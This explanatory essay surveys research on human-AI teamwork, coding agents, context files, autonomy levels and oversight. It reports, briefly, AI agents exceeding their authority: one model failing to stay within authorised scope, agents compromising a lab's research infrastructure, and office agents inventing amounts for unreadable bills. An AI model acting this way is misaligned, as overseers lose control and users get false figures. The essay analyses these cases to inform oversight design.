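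Researchers have also begun to study larger numbers of agents' pull requests. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) lists studies of how reviewers respond to the requests, how the requests fail, and where their messages don't match the code. A misleading message is especially bad for a handoff, since a reviewer is likely to read it first.

### Writing the conventions down

Both comparisons used agents from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents make fewer mistakes. But a better agent would still need to learn that column F feeds the analyst's charts, and the obvious solution is to tell it.

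Programmers do this with context files, often named AGENTS.md, which describe a project and its conventions to any agent that works on it. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested these files with four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried each task with the developers' file, with a file that a language model had written, and with no context file.

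The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4 per cent, and the model-written files lowered it by 2 per cent. Neither difference from having no file was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. On 300 tasks from better-known projects, model-written files made almost no difference to the share solved. They increased costs by 20 per cent or more on both sets of tasks, because the agents explored and tested more.

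But the agents did follow the instructions in the files. The study measured success by tests, and a change can pass them all while ignoring the project's conventions. So the files may have improved what METR's maintainers complained about without affecting the score. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the project's ordinary documentation leaves out, such as unusual conventions. A smaller study of three Python projects, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no measurable gain in correctness, but one way of supplying the context reduced unnecessary test runs.

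The FrontierCode benchmark comes closer to measuring fit. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built it with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. The maintainers wrote the grading criteria for 150 tasks, including which faults would stop them from merging a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Other solutions earn points for the criteria they meet, including readability. The agent receives the project's testing and style guidelines along with the task.

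In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 per cent on all the tasks and 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent. So even with written guidelines, current agents fall well short of these standards. The scores aren't merge rates, and they don't separate wrong code from correct code that fits badly. Lu and colleagues also give no score for human contributors, which would be useful for the reason METR's baseline shows.

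One of their examples shows what guidelines can leave out. The task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, but if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainers considered this a reason to reject Claude's code, though the testing and style guidelines in the example don't mention it.

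An agent can also learn from a record of how a person did the job. Wang and colleagues tried this on two tasks their agents had failed. When they gave an agent the human workflow for the bills, it looked at them one at a time, as the person had, and entered the amounts correctly. The human workflow didn't help on the data analysis task where Manus had got stuck in the folders, probably because the agent could already work out the steps but couldn't carry them out.

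## Do people and AI do better together than either alone?

METR's maintainers judged the agents' code by itself. The analyst cares more about the report she and the AI produce together than about the AI's work alone, and a better AI doesn't guarantee a better report. To find out whether the two do well together, researchers first have to decide what to compare them with.

### Two standards for a team

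Suppose the analyst and the AI each judge 100 pairs of rows that might be duplicates. Working alone, she gets 70 right and the AI gets 85 right. If she sees the AI's answer for each pair before making the final decision, she gets 80 right.

The team does better than she does alone, so it passes one standard. It fails a stricter one, which requires it to beat the better of the two, because the AI alone gets five more pairs right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first kind of success *human augmentation* and the second *human-AI synergy*. If $H$, $A$ and $T$ stand for the performance of the person, the AI and the team, the two conditions are

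$$\text{augmentation: } T>H \qquad\qquad \text{synergy: } T>\max(H,A)$$

The standard that matters depends on whether the AI may do the job alone. If the company requires a person to decide which orders to delete, ten more correct pairs are an improvement. If the analyst is free to accept all the AI's answers, she spends time on a hundred pairs and makes the table worse. She may still be worth involving, even if the average result is worse, because she might prevent a rare but serious mistake. Most wrong deletions may cost a few pounds, but one might lose the company a customer. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument about radiology and bail decisions.

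On decisions like these, a team can pass the stricter standard only if the weaker party is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong, and the team chooses the right answer in enough of those cases. The earlier team that divided the pairs by type of customer met both conditions.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. Because the experiments used different scores, the researchers converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' $g$. Apart from a small correction, it is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$, which describes how much the scores vary:

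$$g\approx\frac{\bar x_{\text{team}}-\bar x_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

The teams beat people working alone by an average of 0.64, so they easily passed the first standard. The true figure may be lower, because there were signs that journals publish such successes more readily than failures. The teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. The table shows how this second comparison varied.

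| Experiments | Number of results | Team against the better party ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |

In decision tasks, people chose from a set of options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The small gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

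The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know more than the AI about a subject are also better at judging when to trust it. Such people may also check its answers more quickly, since someone who knows birds can reject a wrong name at a glance.

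The effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of which party is stronger. In the creation experiments, teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, which suggests that people were usually the stronger party. That may be why teams did well on creation tasks. AI has improved greatly since June 2023 and is probably now the stronger party in many more tasks, including creative ones. If people keep working with it in the same way, the pattern in the table predicts more losses.

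But in more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision, so both worked on the whole problem. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts decided in advance. Their four results averaged a gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87, so the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain.

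Two of the three experiments met the stricter standard. In one, an AI assessed patients' rehabilitation exercises after physical therapists had given it feedback on which features to consider. The combination was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the AI alone. In the other, an AI classified an image itself if it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and otherwise passed the image to a person, much as in learning to defer. Together they classified 84 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 67 per cent for people alone and 75 per cent for the AI alone.

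In the third, an AI wrote summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch. Dividing a task can therefore fail too. A poor first draft may be harder to repair than to replace, and an editor may leave in a mediocre sentence that she would not have written herself.

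### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) let people and an AI divide the work as they liked. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent running GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, write and edit the text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, but only people could submit an advertisement. Ju and Aral did not tell participants until the end whether their partner was a person or an AI, though about 95 per cent of those with an AI guessed that they had one.

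People working with the AI each submitted 50 per cent more advertisements, roughly six compared with four, but a pair of people made more between them than one person with an AI. On a seven-point scale, independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' advertisements were also more alike.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well overall in clicks, cost per click and the time people spent reading the report. Those with better text got more clicks, and Ju and Aral estimate that the human-AI teams' better text raised the click rate by about 1 per cent. This gain, one extra click for every hundred clicks, was too small to show in the overall comparison.

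People with an AI partner made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner, and left 58 per cent of the writing to the AI. In pairs of people, each partner necessarily leaves an average of 50 per cent to the other. People who left more of the writing to the AI got better text but not significantly better images. They also submitted fewer advertisements, perhaps because they were less interested in the task.

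The trial is strong evidence about replacing a human partner with an AI, because partners were assigned at random. It can't show whether a team meets either of the two standards, because neither people nor the AI worked alone. One person working alone might also have made six advertisements in 40 minutes. The results about delegation are weaker than the main comparison, because participants chose how much to delegate.

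### Three ways to use the same AI

Consultants at Boston Consulting Group made similar choices on a harder problem. In a study that Walsh describes in *3 ways to use AI*, researchers gave 244 junior consultants interview notes and financial data on three brands of a fictional company. They asked the consultants to write a memo to the chief executive recommending one brand for investment. Raters then scored whether the consultants had picked the right brand and how persuasive the memo was. All the consultants could use GPT-4 as much or as little as they wanted.

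*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorted the consultants by how they had worked. About 60 per cent were "cyborgs", who went back and forth with the AI on every step. Another 27 per cent were "self-automators", who gave it the whole problem and accepted the answer with few or no changes. The remaining 14 per cent, the "centaurs", kept control of the analysis and used the AI for specific parts of it.

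The centaurs divided their work into pieces much like task fragments. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017. The AI supplied the formula, and the consultant did the calculation in Excel. Other centaurs wrote their own text and had the AI polish it.

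Centaurs picked the right brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs' and more persuasive than the self-automators'. Cyborgs sometimes asked the AI to check its own work, and it convinced them of a wrong answer. Frequent contact with an AI may therefore not be enough to catch its mistakes.

But the consultants chose their own styles. Those who were confident with the numbers may have kept the analysis for themselves, and might have picked the right brand however they used the AI. Going by the percentages, there were also only about 34 centaurs. Among the 66 or so self-automators, 44 per cent handed in the AI's output unchanged, which is close to the AI doing the job alone. The centaurs' greater accuracy is therefore a hint that a careful division can meet the stricter standard. To test this properly, researchers would have to assign the styles at random.

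### Twice as many changes to review

The consultants worked on one memo each, so nobody else had to keep up with them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

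Other things changed at the company during that time, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50 per cent after she starts using AI, while those colleagues' output rises by 10 per cent, the estimated gain is 1.5 divided by 1.1, or about 36 per cent. The main estimate for the company was a 46 per cent gain at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12 percentage points of that came as soon as a developer began using AI, and the rest came as developers used it more.

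The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The average gain after adoption was 42 per cent in one calculation. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't started yet gave lower figures of 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these two methods underestimate a gain that grows over time.

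The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests to review and only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
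| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures imply that for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, 11 had no human reviewer. It now produces 310, and about 99 of them have none. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

The drop in human review had no obvious effect on quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to modify later. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how useful they were. The data came from one company with generous access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than an average.

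Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by a person with an AI closed without explicit review.

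The developers met the first standard, at least in quantity. The study has no results for AI working alone, so it can't test the second. It does show why a gain for one worker may not benefit the whole job. If the analyst produces twice as many reports, the sales director has twice as many to read and may start approving them unread.

### Why do teams fall short?

*Over-reliance* on an AI means accepting its answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its answer when it is right. Either can lead to the same team score. In the invented example, the AI judged 85 pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, and the analyst's final answers were right for 80. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

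| | Mostly over-reliance | Mostly under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong answers that she accepts | 15 | 3 |
| AI's right answers that she overrules | 5 | 17 |
| Final mistakes | 20 | 20 |

In the first case, she needs to be more suspicious of the AI, and in the second she needs to trust it more. Researchers can tell the cases apart only if they record both the AI's answer and the person's final decision for each pair. The average accuracies in the meta-analysis don't include this information, but they do show that people overruled the AI badly when judging hotel reviews. Each review was either genuine or fake, so a drop in accuracy from 73 to 69 per cent means that people overruled four more right answers than wrong ones for every 100 reviews. They could also have accepted many wrong answers.

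People may also accept an AI's work because checking it takes too much time or effort, and this can look exactly like over-reliance. The reviewers who approved pull requests without comment may have trusted the AI too much or had too little time to check, and some of the changes may have needed no comment. Telling people to be careful would help with too much trust but not with too little time. An experiment could separate these two explanations by giving some people more time, or work that is easier to check, and seeing whether they catch more mistakes. Most of the pooled experiments can't separate them because they measured how well people did but not how much time or effort checking took.

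Vaccaro and colleagues favour poor division of the work as the explanation for the losses on many decision tasks. They think the teams might have done better if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly stronger. The image experiment supports them, but three experiments on three different tasks are not enough to show how much of the average loss a better division would remove. Ju and Aral's trial doesn't settle this either, because the researchers never assigned anyone to do the images and leave the text to the AI, though participants could have chosen to.

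*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied how the work was divided. Sixteen people planned trips and another sixteen outlined stories, each in two 15-minute sessions with the same model and tools. In one session, the person led and used the AI for help. In the other, the AI led and called on the person when it needed a preference, a judgement or permission. When planning a trip, for instance, the AI might ask whether the person would rather save money or travel in comfort, then plan around the answer. The AI-led sessions produced better results, and people found them less demanding where the AI was the stronger party.

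This is good evidence that the arrangement matters even when the model is the same, although 32 people is a small sample. It doesn't separate the effect of the form of the AI's part from the effect of having more information. An AI that asks about comfort gets information the other AI may never get, so its plan may be better as well as easier to work with.

None of the trials described in this section varied the form of the AI's part while keeping its quality the same. The meta-analysis indirectly compares experiments where the AI explained its answers with those where it didn't. Teams fell short of the better party by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, so explanations made no clear difference. But an explanation gives people more to read and may not make the answer quicker to check. Bansal and colleagues' game came closer to doing so, because both updates left the AI 85 per cent accurate.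 Players did better when its mistakes stayed where they expected them. But the game tested how well people could predict the mistakes, and every answer had the same format.

The analyst's two spreadsheets would make a more direct test. Researchers could clean one sales table, plant the same mistakes in two copies, and mark the changed cells yellow in only one. They could then give each analyst a copy at random and record how long she took and how many mistakes reached her slides. Some of the planted mistakes should be duplicates the cleaning missed, since the yellow cells don't show those.

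## How does shared work differ from full autonomy?

The analyst could instead give an agent full autonomy by asking for the September report, "same as August", and coming back when the slides are ready. The slides might look the same as if she had helped make them, but full autonomy differs from shared work in who sets the intermediate goals, who keeps track of the state of the work, at what points the work is checked, and who can take over.

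### The same report, made both ways

When the analyst shares the work, she sees the clean table before anyone draws a chart. She may notice that northern sales have dropped and decide that the presentation should explain why. An autonomous agent has to set that intermediate goal itself, using her instruction, the August slides and whatever it finds in the files. If it leads with growth instead, she won't be able to tell from the slides that it could have focused on the drop.

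Shared work needs a record of what is finished, what remains and what the worker has assumed so far, kept where both parties can read it. An example is a spreadsheet with yellow cells and a note that negative amounts are refunds. Maintaining this record takes effort. An autonomous agent can keep the same information in temporary files and notes to itself, which does no harm as long as nobody else has to continue the job.

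In shared work, people check the work at each handoff, so the analyst can catch a wrong deletion before it affects a chart. An autonomous agent may test its own work along the way, but nobody else reviews it until the slides are finished, if at all. By then, one bad assumption about refunds may have changed six charts and a headline.

To take over, the analyst also has to be able to continue the work after stopping the agent. She can finish a half-cleaned sheet herself if she has followed the work, but if she stops an autonomous agent halfway, it could be quicker to start again.

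### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on the agent's capability, the paper describes one agent with the same tools and request at every level. The table applies these descriptions to the four differences. The paper doesn't discuss the state of the work separately, so that column is inferred from its examples.

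| User's role | Who sets intermediate goals | Where the state of the work is | When the user checks | Whether the user can take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | In the user's own files | At every step | The user is always in charge |
| 2. Collaborator | Both, in a plan the user can edit | In a shared document | At any time | Yes, at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, after hearing the user's comments | In a document the user can read and comment on | When the agent asks, or when the user pauses it | Perhaps not, but the user can request changes |
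| 4. Approver | The agent, which displays its plan | With the agent | When the agent is stuck or needs approval | No, the user only approves or supplies what is missing |
| 5. Observer | The agent | With the agent, which keeps a log | By watching the log | No, the user can only switch the agent off |

At level 2, the analyst could keep the decision about unusual orders and work on it while the agent cleans the table. At level 3, she might have to ask the agent to rename a column instead of doing it herself. A level 3 agent might also ask what she wants from the slides, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks her to confirm it.

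Levels 4 and 5 can look the same in a month when nothing goes wrong and no action needs approval. But if the agent can't open the northern office's file, a level 4 agent asks for the password, while a level 5 agent has to find a way around the problem. The office agents that invented amounts for unreadable bills were behaving like level 5 agents, though a person who needed the real amounts would have preferred to be asked.

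Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as the developer's choice. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a simple one can run unsupervised all day. The researchers propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find this level, a tester would run the agent alone, then allow increasing help until it passed a set share of the tasks. But this test would also measure capability. An agent designed to work alone would get a lower autonomy rating if it failed too many tasks, even though its design hadn't changed.

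Companies have started to use the scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales back to the 1978 undersea scale and its 2000 successor. Other scales define the levels differently. At the third level in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), for example, the agent itself decides when to transfer control back to a person.

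The top level also varies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of these scales, describes full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight or control, which is a much stricter standard than producing one sales report without help. The review reports that no such agent is in operation yet.

### Who leads in practice?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website, a random sample from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model labeled each conversation through an Anthropic tool, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of similar conversations.

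The person led and the AI assisted in 72 per cent of the conversations, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2 per cent. That second share was higher for making presentations (58.7 per cent) and spreadsheets (42.9 per cent) than for personal medical guidance (4.9 per cent). The analyst's report therefore resembles the work that people most readily leave to the AI.

People usually led without dividing the task into careful steps. The most common pattern on a six-level scale, at 41 per cent of conversations, was to ask for the whole result at once. High-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long as trivial ones (12.4 turns compared with 6.5), but people divided the work only slightly more. Many seem to have led by reacting to drafts. On consequential tasks, such as a careful email to a client, 60 per cent of conversations mainly involved substantial reworking of the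 AI's output.

Shao and colleagues found friction, which they define as anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7 per cent of the conversations. In 42.0 per cent of these conversations, the user left something out and the AI misread the request. The AI alone caused the friction in 38.6 per cent, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted, and the user alone caused it in 19.4 per cent.

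Some of this friction was useful. The researchers called it productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning. A client may realise what she wants only after rejecting the first logo, for example. Friction was common and often productive in topics such as debugging software and developing a brand. Such topics made up 33.0 per cent of the total but 40.8 per cent of the consequential and high-stakes tasks.

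Users actively tried to recover in 78.7 per cent of the conversations with friction. The table shows how often some of their responses had a productive outcome.

| User's response to friction | Productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenging the AI's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asking for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asking questions to find the misunderstanding | 67.1% |
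| Repairing it directly, for example by supplying missing text | 61.8% |

Rewording the same request worked less well, with an unproductive outcome in 19.8 per cent of cases and in 40.4 per cent when the user had first removed an image. People who challenge the AI's reasoning may know more about the subject, so these rates don't prove that challenging it works better. Still, they show how often a person in the conversation supplies something the AI lacked. An autonomous agent with the same vague request would have to find the missing information or guess.

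The labels may be less accurate than the decimals suggest. For each kind of label, the researchers compared the model's choices with their own on ten conversations from another collection. The choices matched 56 per cent of the time at first, so the researchers revised the instructions until the choices matched on every conversation. But they measured the final agreement on the same conversations they had used for the revisions. They also tested whether the labels separated conversations in a larger sample, but that test doesn't show that the labels were right.

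The study also excluded Anthropic's agentic products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A chatbot stops after every answer until the person replies, which is bound to favour human-led work. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what happens when people give an agent a job and leave.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers some of that missing work, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions by Claude. In coding, then, people still mostly set the intermediate goals but leave the execution to the AI. A Claude model made these classifications too, and Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a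 person, which are the most likely to be fully autonomous.

### The laboratories' own measures

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude led the work under human supervision, which is level AL4 on the company's automation scale, so even this work may not be fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the figure.

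OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also self-reported, instead measures how often people intervened in agents' work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out those with uncertain outcomes. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without it, because the researcher may have changed her mind. But the figure suggests that long tasks still involve a good deal of sharing, even at a company that wants to automate research.

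OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), that system could set its own research questions and would need less supervision, so the AI would set the intermediate goals that people set now.

Nobody outside the companies can easily check these numbers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that used a staff survey as evidence about automated research, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small and there were problems with how the questions were framed. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the September figures, which come from other methods, but it shows how much such measures depend on details that outsiders may not see.

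### The case for letting the AI do the whole task

Working with a person can make a stronger AI less effective. In the pooled experiments where the AI alone outperformed the person alone, teams did clearly worse than the AI. The chess agents that worked well with a weak partner also played worse by themselves. If an AI could find duplicates by comparing forty columns at once, the analyst might overrule it whenever she couldn't see the pattern. Feng and colleagues are wary of full autonomy but accept that it may be justified where the information is so complex that a user's involvement introduces errors.

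Shared work also can't go faster than the person who checks it. Suppose the report takes five hours to produce and one hour to check. If an AI produces it ten times as fast, the total falls from six hours to an hour and a half, which is four times as fast. If the AI took no time, the report would still take an hour. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. It nearly became the constraint at the software company whose developers doubled their output.

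Not every check needs a person. A program can compare the rows and totals of the sales table in a second, so the analyst can spend her hour on the unusual orders. This makes the limit on shared work less severe, but only for faults that a program can recognise.

People may also divide the work badly. In *Human Tool*, the AI-led system by Tang and colleagues, the AI splits a task into smaller and smaller parts and decides who should do each. To help it decide, every participant first filled in a questionnaire about their skills, their knowledge and which decisions they wanted to make.

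In trip planning, AI-led sessions scored 86.7 per cent for accuracy, compared with 72.7 per cent for person-led sessions. A program checked the plans against requirements such as the budget and valid flight numbers. For story outlines, a language model gave the AI-led versions an average score of 68.4, compared with 58.6 for the person-led ones. Twenty human raters also tended to prefer the AI-led outlines, choosing them in 61 per cent of comparisons and the person-led outlines in 37 per cent.

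Mental effort fell by about 20 per cent for the stories. It also fell for the trips, but not by enough to rule out chance. This fits poorly with the authors' explanation, because they expected the AI to be stronger at trip planning and so to take more of the burden off people. Participants said they spent more effort on writing prompts and checking in the other sessions. A few felt "carried along" by the AI, which may be pleasant on a 15-minute task but worrying if the person is responsible for the result.

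These results support letting the AI lead, but not full autonomy. People still supplied preferences and made choices, and the study included no trips or stories made by the AI alone. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user was closest to a consultant. The study used GPT-4o, which has long been surpassed, so a newer model might need fewer answers from the person. It would still have to ask about preferences that only the person knows.

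### The case for keeping a person in the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why a person who only watches a machine makes a poor backup. Designers automate a job partly because they consider operators unreliable, then leave those operators with whatever the designers couldn't automate, including emergencies. But people lose skills they don't use, and they need time to understand what a process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no such time to prepare, and the situation is probably unusual, so she needs more skill than before the job was automated.

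In 2009, for example, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood what was happening and stalled an aircraft that could still fly. It hit the sea less than five minutes later, and all 228 people on board died.

David Autor, an economist, and James Manyika, a Google executive, argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that imperfect automation is often worse than a tool designed to help an expert. A machine that fails to do the whole job also tends to be a bad collaborator, because it gets in the way of the expert it was meant to replace. For example, an agent that delivers finished slides with a warning that "some data could not be processed" leaves the analyst with the hardest part and little to work from.

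The Claude Code data are consistent with this concern. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4 per cent of those with novices. Novices gave up without any code in 19 per cent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work and users, but it couldn't assign expertise at random, and it used the same model to rate both expertise and outcome. If the pattern is real, companies need people who understand the work, and the analyst gained that kind of understanding by cleaning tables and learning what a refund looks like.

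A supporter of autonomy can answer that Bainbridge's argument applies only to machines that need a person to take over when they fail. If an agent hardly ever fails and can stop safely when it does, nobody has to step in quickly, and most sales reports can wait over a weekend. This is a good answer, and it implies that the riskiest arrangement may be in the middle of the scale, where the agent does nearly everything and a person approves it. An approver gets little practice and may stop reading what she approves. Shared work avoids this only if the person does a real part of the job. The analyst could clean the table herself once a quarter, which would take her nearly two extra hours each time.

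In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, oppose developing such agents at all. They reviewed research, products, industry surveys and news reports, then considered how more autonomy would affect fourteen values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. For example, an agent's individually harmless steps may combine into a harmful result, and an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to a bank account could empty the account.

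Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance, which differs from level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent that writes unrestricted code but asks the analyst before it deletes anything could count as fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues but only level 4 for Feng and colleagues. An agent that can run only approved functions but produces the report without her would be level 5 for Feng and colleagues but not fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues. Some people who disagree about full autonomy are therefore talking about different systems.

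Mitchell and colleagues say they found no clear benefit of full autonomy, yet they also write that accurate systems could become more efficient and more helpful as autonomy increases. Their position makes sense if the last step, from limited to unlimited code, adds much more risk than benefit. The paper gives reasons to believe this but doesn't measure the risk or the benefit. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America and people found the mistake by comparing warning systems. This is strong evidence for an independent check before an irreversible act, but weaker evidence that an agent must not finish a spreadsheet alone.

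### When an agent exceeds its authority

An agent can do excellent work and still do something nobody authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report doesn't establish how often this happened or how serious it was, but OpenAI considered it important enough to delay the release.

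OpenAI says it discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

These cases count against giving an agent a goal and broad access, but asking a person to approve its actions may not solve the problem. An agent at level 4 asks only when it recognises that an action needs approval, and Feng and colleagues list how to recognise such actions as an open question. If the agent thinks it may use the payroll folder, it won't ask the analyst, so she has no chance to refuse. She also couldn't read every command as it runs.

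Supporters of autonomy can therefore argue for limits outside the agent, such as an account that can't open the payroll folder. These limits are better protection than the analyst's attention, and shared work needs them too. But they cover only what someone thought of in advance. An agent has to be able to edit the sales table to clean it, so file permissions won't stop it from changing refunds it mistakes for errors, and someone who knows the business has to notice the change.

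### Which tasks suit which arrangement?

A rough calculation can help the analyst decide whether to check a finished report. Let $p$ be the probability of a serious mistake, $r$ the probability that she would catch it, $L$ the time lost if it got through, and $c$ the time the check takes. The check saves time on average if

$$p\,r\,L>c$$

Suppose a person spends 30 minutes checking each report an AI writes, one report in twenty contains a serious mistake, and she catches 80 per cent of those mistakes. The check is worthwhile if a missed mistake would waste more than 12.5 hours. If the AI improves and only one report in a hundred has such a mistake, that threshold rises to 62.5 hours. If she then gets bored and catches only 40 per cent, it rises to 125 hours.

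| Share of reports with a serious mistake | Share of mistakes she catches | Check is worthwhile if a missed mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 12.5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 62.5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 125 hours |

For a routine internal report, few mistakes would do that much harm, so a better AI strengthens the case for autonomy. But if the sales director will use the figures to set next year's targets for forty people, a single mistake easily could. The calculation also covers only the check at the end, so it leaves out what the analyst learns during the work and any decision that was hers to make.

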